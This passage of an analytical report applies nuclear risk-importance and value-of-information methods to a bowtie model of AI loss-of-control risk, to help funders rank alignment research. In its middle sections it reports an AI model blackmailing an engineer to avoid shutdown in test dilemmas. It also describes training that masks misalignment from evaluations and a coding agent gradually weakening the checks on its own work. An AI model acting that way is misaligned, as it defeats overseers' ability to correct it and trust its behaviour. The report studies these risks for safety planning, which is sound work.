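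The bowtie modellers gave each safeguard on a path its own value, so their formula has no squared terms. But the entry for redundant kill switches, a failure probability of 0.60, may contain one. If it represents two identical switches that fail independently, each must fail about 77% of the time. Halving that rate for both switches would lower the entry from 0.60 to 0.15, rather than 0.30 (own calculation). A funder who asks engineers how much they could improve "the kill switch" therefore needs to know whether their answer refers to one switch or the pair.

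When risk is linear in q, expected risk depends only on the mean of q, so a funder who wants to minimise expected risk can ignore how widely the possible research results are spread. A squared term makes the spread matter too. Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena (2018), in *Which parameters are important?*, work through a model that multiplies two uncertain inputs, and the expected product is the product of their means plus a term for the correlation between them. If both inputs are the same unknown q, the added term is the variance of q.

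Suppose a risky redesign of the two monitors would leave q at either 0.10 or 0.90, with equal chances. The mean of q is still 0.50, but the expected value of q² rises from 0.25 to 0.41, so the expected risk on the path rises by 64%. An analyst who uses only the mean would miss this increase and judge the redesign neutral.

### Differential importance

Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, proposed a measure that includes the size of each change. Their differential importance measure (DIM) supposes that every input changes by a small amount, and gives the share of the total change in risk that comes from one of them:

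DIMᵢ = BᵢΔqᵢ / (B₁Δq₁ + B₂Δq₂ + … + BₙΔqₙ)

Here Δqᵢ is the change in the failure probability of safeguard i. The analyst has to supply these changes, or at least their relative sizes. Equal absolute changes reproduce the B order, and equal percentage changes reproduce the FV order. Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues point out that an analyst who ranks by B or FV is therefore implicitly assuming the corresponding kind of change.

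A funder who uses B therefore assumes that every research direction would lower its safeguard's failure probability by the same number of percentage points, while one who uses FV assumes that each would lower it by the same percentage. Nothing about the research supports either assumption, and DIM allows any other pattern of improvements. The table gives DIM for the bowtie model under both assumptions and under an invented pattern in which interpretability improves three times as much as every other safeguard (own calculations).

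| Safeguard | Equal absolute changes | Equal percentage changes | Interpretability improves three times as much (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and model scaling controls | 20.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Scalable alignment techniques | 18.4% | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 11.9% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| International governance frameworks | 11.5% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| The other seven together | 37.6% | 42.0% | 30.3% |

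Assuming equal absolute changes instead of equal percentage changes can greatly alter a ranking. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, compares the two rankings for 20 events from a nuclear plant model, using made-up failure probabilities that differ by a factor of up to about 50. The event that ranks first under equal percentage changes ranks seventh under equal absolute changes, and the one that ranks fifteenth rises to first. The correlation between the rankings, calculated with a method that gives extra weight to the top places, is −0.32.

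The choice between B and FV matters much less in the bowtie model, because the failure probabilities range only from 0.40 to 0.65. Only five of the 55 pairs of safeguards change order (own calculation). The third column of figures shows a much bigger effect. A funder of alignment research should probably worry less about choosing between B and FV than about whether the research directions would have similar effects.

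Another advantage of DIM is that, unlike FVs, DIMs can be added across a group of safeguards. Under equal absolute changes, scalable alignment, interpretability and corrigibility training together have a DIM of about 37%. Adding DIMs is valid only for small changes, because large simultaneous improvements to different safeguards interact.

### The bowtie model's sensitivity chart

The bowtie modellers' sensitivity analysis also depends on how much they assume each input changes. Their chart, which has a bar for each group of inputs they tested, largely repeats the B ranking because they moved every safeguard by the same 0.10. If they had set the ranges as a fixed percentage of each point value, the chart would have repeated the FV ranking instead.

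The order of the bars differs from the B order only because the modellers grouped the hardware failsafe and the kill switches together as shutdown mechanisms. Their combined bar is longer than the one for access control. Individually, the failsafe would change the total by 2.7% and the kill switches by 2.9%, both less than the figure of about 4% for access control (own calculation).

Grouping also affects the longest bar, which is for the threats' base probabilities. The modellers varied all six together, and the total risk ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. Varying all the safeguards together in the same way would have given a wider range, from 6.6% to 20.8% (own calculation). So the chart is not good evidence that the threats' base probabilities matter more than the safeguards.

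Because the modellers left out compute controls, someone looking at the chart would naturally conclude that scalable alignment matters most among the safeguards.

A deeper problem is what the 0.10 stands for. The modellers chose the ranges to express doubt about the present failure probabilities. Containment controls, for instance, might fail 50% or 70% of the time. But when they discuss the results, they treat the low end of a range as a strengthened barrier. Doubt about how well a safeguard works now doesn't tell us how much research could improve it. Research might do little for a safeguard whose failure rate is unknown, while one project could fix an obvious flaw in a well-understood safeguard. A chart for research funders would need ranges for what the research could achieve.

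### How predictable are the effects of alignment research?

Recent work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggests that such ranges would be hard to set. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of test.

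The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then changed how they generated the transcripts so that the AI was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons for declining to misbehave. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of transcripts.

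A dataset one twenty-eighth the size then did equally well, although it looked less like the tests. It consists of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this revision, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

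A funder could hardly have told the two versions of the advice project apart on paper. The version with the revision step lowered the misbehaviour rate by about 21 points, and the version without it by 3. This sevenfold difference is larger than the 5.4-fold range of B across the whole bowtie model. A test score is not a failure probability as the bowtie model defines it, but if the same proportions carried over to scalable alignment techniques, total risk would fall by 5.5 points with the revision step and by 0.8 points without it (own calculation). FV would be 0.47 in both cases because it describes the safeguard, not the project.

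Researchers can do better than guess at a method's effect. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they expected training on documents about the constitution to help too. When they trained on these documents together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They may have been able to predict the direction of this effect, but its size is harder to predict. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and that this limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings.

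Even a measured effect may not carry over to situations outside the test. Anthropic trained a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on situations too similar to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it. In the bowtie model, a project that did this might appear to improve alignment techniques while making safety audits worse.

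*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports more generally that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An expert who estimated the effect of such training from results in one context would probably overestimate it.

Research directions also change. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to work mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks fully, and now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. An estimate of what "interpretability" would achieve, made when the word meant the earlier programme, may therefore be a poor guide to the work a funder would pay for now.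 These decisions do not show that the earlier work failed.

### Asking experts for the size of the change

With no record of past effects to use, a funder would have to ask experts. Risk analysts call this elicitation when they do it in a structured way and record the answers as probabilities. For one research direction and one safeguard, it could go like this:

1. **Fix the comparison.** Ask how much lower the failure probability would be in 2032 if a programme received $10 million than if it did not. Without the second half of the question, experts may give the programme credit for progress that would have happened anyway.
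2. **Define failure.** "Interpretability fails" could mean that a tool misses a deceptive model, or that it raises an alarm and the company deploys the model anyway. Experts who have different meanings in mind will give answers that cannot sensibly be averaged.
3. **Ask for the extremes before the best guess.** Each expert gives a low, a high and a middle value for the change, with probabilities attached. The range should be able to include no effect, and also harm.
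4. **Compare reasons.** The experts answer separately, discuss where they differ, and then revise their answers if they want to.
5. **Calculate the mean change and multiply it by B.** If the safeguard shares a parameter with another on the same path, the analyst has to put the whole distribution through the model instead.

Ranking programmes by their mean effect can give a different order from ranking them by their most likely effect. In an invented example, experts think a programme in interpretability has a 60% chance of changing nothing, a 25% chance of lowering the failure probability by 0.05, a 10% chance of lowering it by 0.20 and a 5% chance of lowering it by 0.40. The mean reduction is 0.0525, which would remove 0.44 percentage points of total risk. For a programme in scalable alignment, they give a 20% chance of no change, a 60% chance of a reduction of 0.03 and a 20% chance of a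 reduction of 0.06. The mean reduction is 0.03, which would remove 0.39 percentage points. Interpretability ranks first by the mean, although it would most likely change nothing.

The ranking is fragile, though. If the chance of the biggest breakthrough were 2% instead of 5%, and the chance of no change were 3 percentage points higher, interpretability would remove only 0.34 points and rank second. Experts have very little experience to help them choose between 2% and 5% for such an event.

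Elicitation also takes much more work than calculating FV, RAW or B, which need no judgements beyond those already in the model. Eight research directions and 11 safeguards make 88 pairs. With four questions per pair and five minutes per question, each expert would need about 29 hours. Asking only about the safeguard that each direction mainly affects would reduce this to less than three hours, but it would miss side benefits, such as improvements to corrigibility training from interpretability tools. FV could help to shorten the list less arbitrarily, by identifying safeguards that would remove little more risk even if they were perfect.

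The people who know most about a research direction often work in it and may benefit if it is funded. A funder can check their judgement by asking them to predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues would have provided good questions, such as how far the misbehaviour rate would fall after training on 10,000 very similar dilemmas. Experts who did well on such questions might still be poor at predicting how likely a safeguard is to fail against a much more capable system. If they did badly, the funder would have good reason to widen the experts' ranges and to distrust any ranking that depended on a narrow range.

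## What if research would create a safeguard the model lacks?

A safeguard missing from the risk model has no failure probability, so its FV, RAW and Birnbaum importance are undefined rather than zero. A funder reading a ranked list can't see the difference, because the safeguard isn't on the list.

A funder who works from such a list will consider only research on safeguards the modellers had already thought of. In an existing nuclear plant this may matter little, since most decisions are about equipment the plant already has. But much alignment research aims to create things that do not exist yet. Suppose a team proposes self-report training, which would teach AI systems to disclose goals they would otherwise hide. If it worked, it would probably help against deceptive alignment and loss of corrigibility, but it matches none of the bowtie model's 11 safeguards.

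### Adding a safeguard that always fails

The simplest repair is to add self-report training to both of those paths as a safeguard with a failure probability of 1, since nobody has built it. This placeholder event multiplies each path's probability by 1, so the total stays at 12.4%, but the analyst can now vary the safeguard's failure probability.

RAW cannot rank placeholders, because each is already certain to fail and so has a RAW of 1, however promising the idea. In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood studied which equipment inside a reactor's containment building should be able to withstand the harsh conditions after an accident. They added 250 events for equipment failing in those conditions, gave each a probability of 1, and noted that RAW "does not play a role" in determining their importance.

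FV still works. For a placeholder, it is the share of present risk on the paths that the new safeguard would cut. Self-report training would be on the same two paths as interpretability, so its FV is also 0.34. Perfect self-report training would therefore remove about a third of the risk, or 4.2 percentage points (own calculation). If it failed half the time, it would remove 2.1 points. In general:

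risk removed = FV × R × (1 − q)

Here R is the present total risk and q is the probability that the safeguard would fail once built. FV does not depend on q, so an idea that would almost never work can have a very high FV if it applies to many paths. The table compares self-report training with two other invented ideas. The FVs and the risk removed are this report's own calculations from the bowtie model and the invented values of q.

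| Idea | Paths it would act on | FV | RAW | q once built (invented) | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A broad idea that rarely works | All six | 1.00 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 points |
| Self-report training | Deceptive alignment, loss of corrigibility | 0.34 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.1 points |
| A narrow idea that nearly always works | Malicious misuse | 0.20 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.2 points |

FV ranks the three ideas in exactly the wrong order. It is more useful for ruling ideas out, and nuclear analysts already use upper bounds to do this. US rules require an operator applying to renew a reactor's licence to consider possible improvements against severe accidents, unless an earlier environmental review has done so. One such analysis, the NRC's *SAMA Cost/Benefit Screening Analysis* (2001), covers four proposals for a plant's batteries, including extra capacity and fuel cells. The analysts assumed "Batteries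 perfect for 24 hours" instead of modelling each proposal, and rejected all four. They also rejected a proposed system to protect against a large loss of coolant, after setting the frequency of that accident to zero.

An idea can be rejected if even a perfect version of it would not be worth its cost. This test would reject few ideas in the bowtie model, because a perfect safeguard on even the least likely path would remove 1.5 percentage points of risk.

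### What a placeholder leaves out

To add a placeholder, an analyst has to know which paths the safeguard would act on. Self-report training would have an FV of 0.22 if it worked only against deceptive alignment, and 0.47 if it also worked against loss of corrigibility and recursive self-improvement (own calculations). Early in a project, even the researchers may not know which of these is right.

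The failure probability also has to describe the situation in which the safeguard matters. On the deceptive alignment path, self-report training makes a difference only if corrigibility training, interpretability and scalable alignment techniques have all failed. A system that has got past all three may also be unusually good at lying about its goals. Suppose self-report training fails 50% of the time overall, but 80% of the time when the other safeguards on its paths have failed. It would then remove only 0.8 points of risk, instead of 2.1. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024) describes much of risk analysis as a search for links like this, where one cause can defeat several safeguards that the designers counted as separate.

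A new safeguard can also create risks. A placeholder cannot represent this, because lowering its failure probability from 1 can only reduce the total. Suppose a developer gives a monitoring AI the power to shut down other systems, and this halves the risk on the same two paths. If the monitor also has a 3% chance of going wrong, and the existing safeguards would miss this 40% of the time, it adds 1.2 points of risk and its net benefit falls from 2.1 points to 0.9. If that chance were 8%, the monitor would add more risk than it removes. To include such effects, the analyst has to add a path to the model as well as a safeguard.

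Some research, such as work on provably safe AI architectures, would change the system so much that the old diagram no longer applies. If developers could prove that a system had certain safety properties, some of the six threats might disappear, and new ones might take their place, such as a proof that relies on a false assumption about the world. No importance measure calculated from the old model would describe these changes. A funder would need to model the new design separately and compare the two totals. If the new design had a total risk of 6%, and the research had a one-in-ten chance of producing it and persuading developers to use it, the expected reduction would be about 0.6 percentage points. Both inputs are invented, and a funder would have little evidence for either.

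### When research finds a new threat path

Research can also reveal that a risk model is incomplete. The bowtie modellers acknowledge leaving out some risks, such as the "accidental emergence" of dangerous AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, describes another risk that a risk model might omit, in which an AI coding agent could gradually weaken the checks on its own work. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, which become part of the company's codebase. Reviewers then judge the agent's later work against a standard that it helped to write, so any systematic bias in its work becomes harder to notice.

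Suppose the modellers add this as a seventh path. They give it a base probability of 0.10 and two existing safeguards, red-team testing (0.50) and oversight protocols (0.55). These choices are invented. The new path has a probability of 0.0275, so the calculated total rises from 12.4% to 15.2%. The actual risk has not changed, but a funder who scores projects by the change in calculated risk would give this one minus 2.75 points.

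The discovery also moves red-team testing from ninth to third in the FV ranking and oversight protocols from last to fifth (own calculation). A funder using the old ranking would have neglected both.

Now suppose a second project builds a safeguard for the new path, and the safeguard has a failure probability of 0.40. The total risk falls to 13.5%, which is still higher than the original 12.4%. The two projects together therefore appear to have increased the risk, although the safeguard reduced it by 1.65 percentage points. The fair comparison uses the updated model for both dates, which gives 15.2% before the safeguard and 13.5% after it.

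That comparison credits the safeguard but not the discovery, which helps people make better choices. Value of information measures that benefit. Scoring by calculated risk can also give credit for a reduction in risk that never happened. A project that persuaded the modellers to delete the malicious misuse path would be credited with removing 2.5 points of risk, even if it had prevented no misuse. A developer that has to report its calculated risk to a regulator therefore has a reason to fund research that lowers the figure and avoid research that raises it.

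An allowance for unknown paths would reduce this problem. Carlsmith makes one by adding a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his six premises. If the bowtie model had included 2.75 points for unknown paths, the modellers could have moved those points to the seventh path when they discovered it, and the total would have stayed at 15.2%. But nobody can check the size of such an allowance in advance, or use an importance measure to divide it among safeguards.

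### Top Event Prevention Analysis

Robert Youngblood, Dick Worrell and colleagues developed Top Event Prevention Analysis, the alternative that ACRS mentioned, in 1988. It was first used to decide which equipment at a waste-handling facility needed special treatment to prevent a radioactive release. An analyst looks for a set of safeguards that would be enough to prevent the top event, instead of scoring each safeguard separately.

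Such a prevention set must include at least one safeguard from every minimal cut set, so that no path to the harm stays open if every safeguard in the set works. It is minimal if removing any member would open a path. An analyst who wants more protection can choose a higher level. A level 2 set includes at least two safeguards from every minimal cut set, and a level 3 set includes at least three.

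The bowtie model has 18 minimal prevention sets at level 1, and the smallest have three members (own calculation). There are six of these:

- Four combine compute controls with either scalable alignment or interpretability, and with either governance or access control.
- Two combine scalable alignment and governance with either the hardware failsafe or the kill switches.

The top three safeguards by FV (scalable alignment, compute controls and governance) happen to be one of these sets. The top three by RAW are not, because interpretability replaces governance, which leaves no safeguard on the malicious misuse path. If research lowered the failure probability of each chosen safeguard to 0.10 and every other safeguard failed completely, total risk would be 5.9% with the top three by FV and 13.7% with the top three by RAW (own calculation).

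Blanchard and Youngblood ran a similar test on their reactor model. They grouped the equipment into about 50 types, of which 13 passed the usual threshold for FV. They assumed that these 13 would survive an accident and all the others would fail. The calculated frequency of core damage was 0.00018 per year, over seven times the normal 0.000024. With a prevention set of 17 types instead, the frequency was only 0.000025. The comparison slightly favours the prevention set because it protects four more types, and a lower FV threshold would also have selected more. Even so, an analyst who used only the FV threshold would not have known that 13 types were too few.

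Their smaller example, an air supply with three compressors and a backup supply of nitrogen, shows how this happens. The usual thresholds select the nitrogen equipment and the air filters but none of the compressors, because each compressor has two others to replace it. If the plant neglected all three, the air supply would stop. *Deciding with Thresholds* (Borgonovo and Cillo, 2017) cites this as a limitation of importance measures at the design stage, when the components with the highest scores may not form a working system.

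Prevention analysis can also show where a safeguard is missing. In the bowtie model, level 3 is impossible because malicious misuse has only two safeguards. Youngblood and colleagues had the same problem in a reactor model with nearly 150,000 cut sets, so their software inserted a "slack variable" wherever a cut set had too few events to meet the chosen level. Their results list 27 slack variables. Each marks a place where a new safeguard might belong, although an analyst may decide that the existing ones are reliable enough.

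Another advantage is that the analyst does not need to know how likely each path is. This suits the bowtie model, because little evidence supports its probabilities. However, a path with a probability of 0.015 gets as much protection as one with 0.027. The method also does not rank the members of a set, since each is necessary, and it may produce far too many sets. Blanchard and Youngblood's reactor model produced more than 180,000, from which they chose one that protected the fewest types of equipment. A funder could choose by cost in the same way, but funding only two of the three members could leave a path completely open.

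A prevention set is enough to stop the top event only if every safeguard in it works. At present values, scalable alignment, compute controls and governance would all work only about 15% of the time (own calculation). Nuclear analysts often give no credit to equipment that is likely to fail, and by that standard none of the 11 safeguards would count. For alignment research, a prevention set is better understood as a list of safeguards that researchers would have to make reliable.

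*Risk significance and safety significance* (Youngblood, 2001) turned the same idea into a score for single components, called "prevention worth". A component's prevention worth is high if the combinations of working equipment that include it contribute a lot to preventing the top event. A safeguard that does not exist yet is in no working combination, so this score would presumably be as unhelpful for placeholders as RAW.

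### Looking for missing safeguards

Prevention analysis starts from the cut sets in the model, so it can show that a known path needs another safeguard but cannot identify unknown paths. A better bow-tie diagram may not help much either. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) says that such diagrams often make existing knowledge explicit without generating new knowledge.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that a list of component failures would miss. The analyst first decides which losses are unacceptable and which states of the system could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who controls what, including the commands each controller can give and the feedback it receives. For every command, the analyst considers how it could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early or too late, or stop it too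 soon. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each error.

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, reconstructing the company's safeguards from public documents. One unsafe command they found is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has already done harm. The safety team might have noticed the problem but taken too long to get approval, or the warning might have been waiting in a queue. The shutdown mechanism works in both cases. In the bowtie model, research on more reliable kill switches would get credit for improving this path, even though the company needs faster monitoring or a quicker decision.

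They also checked whether companies' published safety frameworks, together with regulations and similar documents, describe a complete system of control. Four important tasks, including incident reporting and pausing or restricting the AI, had no named person or team responsible for them. The documents name somebody who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may well have assigned these tasks internally without saying so publicly, so one would have to ask a company whether the gaps are real.

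A funder could turn some of these findings into placeholders. Suppose an analyst judges that a team with clear authority to reduce deployment would help against recursive self-improvement and power seeking. The placeholder's FV would be 0.29, so the team could remove at most 3.6 percentage points of risk (own calculation). That bound is too high for a team at one company, because the bowtie model covers all advanced AI until 2070 and the team could do nothing about systems elsewhere.

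Other findings cannot be modeled with a placeholder. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company's safeguards could all weaken together over months. Staff grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same time. Each decision is reasonable, and no component fails. In the bowtie model, the nearest equivalent is raising every failure probability at once. Raising each by 0.10 would add more risk than perfect alignment techniques would remove. Research on preventing this drift could therefore be very valuable, but the model has no single path or safeguard to attach it to.

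STPA does not use probabilities, so it does not rank the hazards it finds. It also depends on the analysts' judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts using the same documents would find a different set of hazards. They deliberately did not rank theirs because they think estimating likelihood and severity from public information would give a false impression of precision. They leave the ranking to people inside AI companies, who can see past incident records, the number of alerts and how much time reviewers have for each change.

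## What if research mainly reduces uncertainty?

FV and RAW do not measure the benefit of finding out how well a safeguard works, because analysts normally calculate both from a single average estimate of its failure probability. Much alignment research produces this kind of knowledge. For example, an evaluation might show how often an interpretability tool misses deception in a model trained to deceive, without improving the tool. The finding is useful if it leads someone to a better decision, such as delaying a deployment. The value of information measures how much the decision improves, so calculating it requires a description of the decision, which FV and RAW do not need.

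### Chance and lack of knowledge

A failure probability of 0.50 can reflect uncertainty that research could reduce or uncertainty that it cannot. Suppose a monitor checks a random half of an AI agent's actions. Its designers know that it will miss half of them, but no amount of study will tell them which half. Now suppose an interpretability tool fails against deceptive systems either 10% or 90% of the time, and its developer considers the two rates equally likely. The average is again 0.50, but research could show which rate is correct.

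Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory, meaning chance, and the second epistemic, meaning lack of knowledge. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a levee. The highest water level the levee will face is a matter of chance, while its strength is a fact that engineers do not fully know, so study reduces only the uncertainty about its strength.

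In the bowtie model, total risk is 9.1% if interpretability fails 10% of the time and 15.8% if it fails 90% of the time. The average is 12.4%, as before. At the average failure probability, FV is 0.34 and RAW is 1.34, the same as for a safeguard known to fail half the time (own calculation, with 10% and 90% as invented inputs).

An analyst could instead calculate FV separately for each case. Interpretability's FV would be 0.09 if the tool usually works, ranking it ninth among the 11 safeguards, and 0.48 if it usually fails, ranking it second (own calculation). In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith similarly recalculated RAW for the NASA lunar model using many random draws of the failure probabilities. The resulting ranges overlapped too much to separate important from unimportant events with certainty. Such ranges give a funder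 reason to distrust the ranking, but they don't show whether it would be worth paying to resolve the uncertainty.

Borgonovo and Smith propose an "epistemic" RAW, which divides the risk once a part has failed by the risk now, after averaging each over everything the analyst does not know. They prove that if the uncertain probabilities are independent, it equals ordinary RAW calculated from their means. Interpretability therefore still scores 1.34 in both situations.

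The two versions differ when parts share an unknown failure rate, as parts of the same design usually do. When Borgonovo and Smith accounted for these shared rates in the lunar model, one event's RAW rose from 10.6 to 15.9. Of the 342 events that affected the risk but could not end the mission alone, 322 changed rank, by 13 places on average.

The two identical monitors from the earlier example show why. Each fails either 10% or 90% of the time, depending on whether the design is good. If both failure probabilities are set to their average of 0.50, the RAW of one monitor is 2. But the expected chance that both fail is again 0.41, so switching one off would raise the expected risk by a factor of only 1.22. Discovering that one has failed would double the expected risk, because the failure is evidence that the design is bad (own calculation). Epistemic RAW is meant to include such evidence,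 although Borgonovo and Smith note that analysts usually leave it out. With or without that evidence, epistemic RAW measures how much a failure would matter rather than the benefit of studying the safeguard.

### Which inputs make the total uncertain?

Uncertainty importance measures come closer. The most common one is the share of the variance in total risk that comes from one input:

share of variance = Var(E[R | x]) / Var(R)

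Here E[R | x] is the expected total risk once the analyst knows the input x. If learning x would change that expectation a lot, x has a large share. Statisticians call this share the first-order Sobol' index.

This measure does distinguish the two safeguards. If interpretability could fail either 10% or 90% of the time and every other input has the range the bowtie modellers gave it, interpretability accounts for more than 85% of the variance. If it is known to fail half the time, it accounts for none of the variance (own calculation).

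With the modellers' own range of 0.40 to 0.60, interpretability's share is only about 7%. Compute controls have the largest share, at about a fifth, followed by scalable alignment at about a sixth (own calculation, counting a repeated safeguard as one input). Like the modellers' sensitivity chart, this ranking mostly matches the Birnbaum ranking, though with larger gaps between safeguards.

Ranking inputs by variance is flawed because an input can account for most of the variance without affecting any decision. Straub and colleagues found a clear example in Switzerland, where the national cooperative for radioactive waste had to choose among three sites for an underground repository. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising strongly affects that probability at every site. But Nördlich Lägern has the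 lowest probability whatever the rate, so learning the rate would not change which site is best on this criterion. The same was true of every other uncertain input in the model.

Their other case is a proposed flood basin on the Danube, expected to cost about €42 million and prevent about €49 million of damage. Of the three inputs they report, indirect damage, such as lost business, accounted for the largest share of the variance, 34%. Learning its true size was worth up to €215,000. These figures assume a discount rate of 2% a year for future benefits. At 1%, the basin is such a good investment that learning the size of the indirect damage is worth practically nothing, even though indirect damage still accounts for 34% of the variance.

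The variance ranking is right for one kind of decision, which is choosing a number as close as possible to an unknown quantity when the loss grows with the square of the error. In that case, each input's share of the variance equals its share of the total value of information. An analyst whose only task is to publish an accurate estimate of the risk may be in roughly this position, but a developer deciding whether to deploy is not.

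### The value of knowing before choosing

Felli and Hazen proposed a measure based on decisions in 1998, for medicine, and Pörn had proposed the same one for nuclear safety in 1997. Its name is the expected value of partial perfect information. "Perfect" means that the decision-maker learns the exact value of an input, and "partial" means that the other inputs stay uncertain. The calculation has three steps:

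1. Find the best action given what the decision-maker knows now, and its expected value.
2. For each possible value of the input, find the action that would be best if the decision-maker knew that value.
3. Average the results of step 2 over the possible values, and subtract the result of step 1.

As a formula:

V(x) = E[max E(u | a, x)] − max E(u | a)

Here a is an action, u is the value of the outcome, each maximum is over the available actions, and the outer average is over x. V(x) cannot be negative, since a decision-maker who learns x can always stick to the original plan. It is zero if the same action is best for every value of x. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that the value of information can also be defined as the most one should pay for the information.

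Suppose a government has to decide whether to let developers deploy advanced AI with the safeguards in the bowtie model. It considers the benefits worth a 14% risk of losing control, and refusing would eliminate the risk. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is optimistic because developers in other countries might deploy anyway.

The expected risk is 12.4%, so without further research the government allows deployment. Suppose it could first learn how often interpretability fails. If interpretability fails 10% of the time, the risk is 9.1% and the government still allows deployment. If it fails 90% of the time, the risk is 15.8%, which is 1.8 percentage points more than the benefits justify, so the government refuses. The chance of a 90% failure rate is one half, so learning the rate before deciding is worth 0.9 percentage points of risk.

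Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, derive a general formula for decisions of this type, in which an owner either accepts a system as it is or pays to replace it. For a list of possible cases, it is:

V(x) = sum of P(x) × |R(x) − t|, over the cases where knowing x changes the decision

R(x) is the risk if x is true, and t is the highest acceptable risk. When the decision is whether to replace a system, t is the cost of replacement divided by the cost of failure. If a failure costs 100 times as much as a replacement, the owner should replace the system when its failure probability exceeds 1%.

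The table applies the formula to the interpretability example at five thresholds (own calculations). FV is 0.34 in every row.

| Highest acceptable risk | Decision without the study | If interpretability fails 10% of the time | If it fails 90% of the time | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 0 |
| 10% | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | 0.5 points |
| 12.4% | Either | Allow | Refuse | 1.7 points |
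| 14% | Allow | Allow | Refuse | 0.9 points |
| 20% | Allow | Allow | Allow | 0 |

Knowledge is most valuable when the decision is close. At 10%, it is valuable for the opposite reason from the one at 14%, since good news would let the government gain benefits it would otherwise have refused.

Because the result is in units of risk, a funder can compare a study with research that improves a safeguard. At a threshold of 14%, finding out how often interpretability fails would be worth as much as lowering its average failure probability from 0.50 to 0.39 (own calculation). If the study would cost much less than that improvement, it is the better use of money, even though it doesn't make any system safer by itself.

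The same fact can also matter for a different decision. Suppose the threshold is 20%, so deployment will go ahead whatever the study finds, and a funder can afford one of two hypothetical projects. One would halve interpretability's failure probability, and the other would lower international governance's from 0.55 to 0.25. On average, the interpretability project removes 2.1 points of risk and the governance project 2.4, so the funder would choose governance. But if interpretability fails 90% of the time, halving that rate would remove 3.8 points. Learning the failure rate before choosing would therefore let the funder remove another 0.7 points on average (own calculation), although it would not change the government's deployment decision.

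### Borgonovo and Cillo's decision worth

Calculating the value of information usually requires someone to put a value on every possible outcome. Borgonovo and Cillo point out that this is often impossible in risk analysis, because there may be several decision-makers or the analyst may not know who will decide. Their measure, decision worth, avoids the problem by considering only two outcomes, the top event happening or not. For a yes-or-no decision with a risk threshold t, it is:

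decision worth = q × max(1 − R × RAW, 1 − t) + (1 − q) × max(1 − R/RRW, 1 − t) − max(1 − R, 1 − t)

The measure requires no new runs of the risk model, because analysts already have the total risk with the safeguard failed (R × RAW) and with it perfect (R/RRW). For interpretability, these risks are 16.6% and 8.3%. At a threshold of 14%, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.917 − 0.876, or about 1.3 points (own calculation).

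Borgonovo and Cillo tried the measure on a study of coolant loss at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, which has 48 basic events. When they set the threshold somewhat below the calculated risk, so that the design was unacceptable, only the failure of one pump had any decision worth, because perfecting any other single part would have left the risk too high. When they set it at a tenth of the calculated risk, no single event had any decision worth, and at least 10 events would have needed improvement together. FV and RAW cannot show that improving one part would be insufficient, because they do not include a threshold.

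Decision worth, though, measures the value of learning in advance whether a safeguard will fail, while a funder of research would want to know the value of learning how often it fails. The formula uses only q, R, RAW, RRW and t, which are the same for a safeguard known to fail half the time and for one that fails either 10% or 90% of the time, so both have a decision worth of 1.3 points. But learning the failure rate is worth 0.9 points for the second safeguard and nothing for the first, whose rate is already known.

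Straub and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in an invented example about flood protection. Knowing the greatest future load on the system would be worth €1.88 million, but nobody can know it. The most that could be learned by studying the load would be worth €0.92 million. They recommend judging each input against the second figure.

Decision worth is still useful as an upper limit, since learning how often a safeguard fails can never be worth more than learning whether it will fail. The two are worth the same if the safeguard either always works or always fails and nobody knows which. This could be nearly true of an interpretability tool that either can or cannot detect a particular form of deception.

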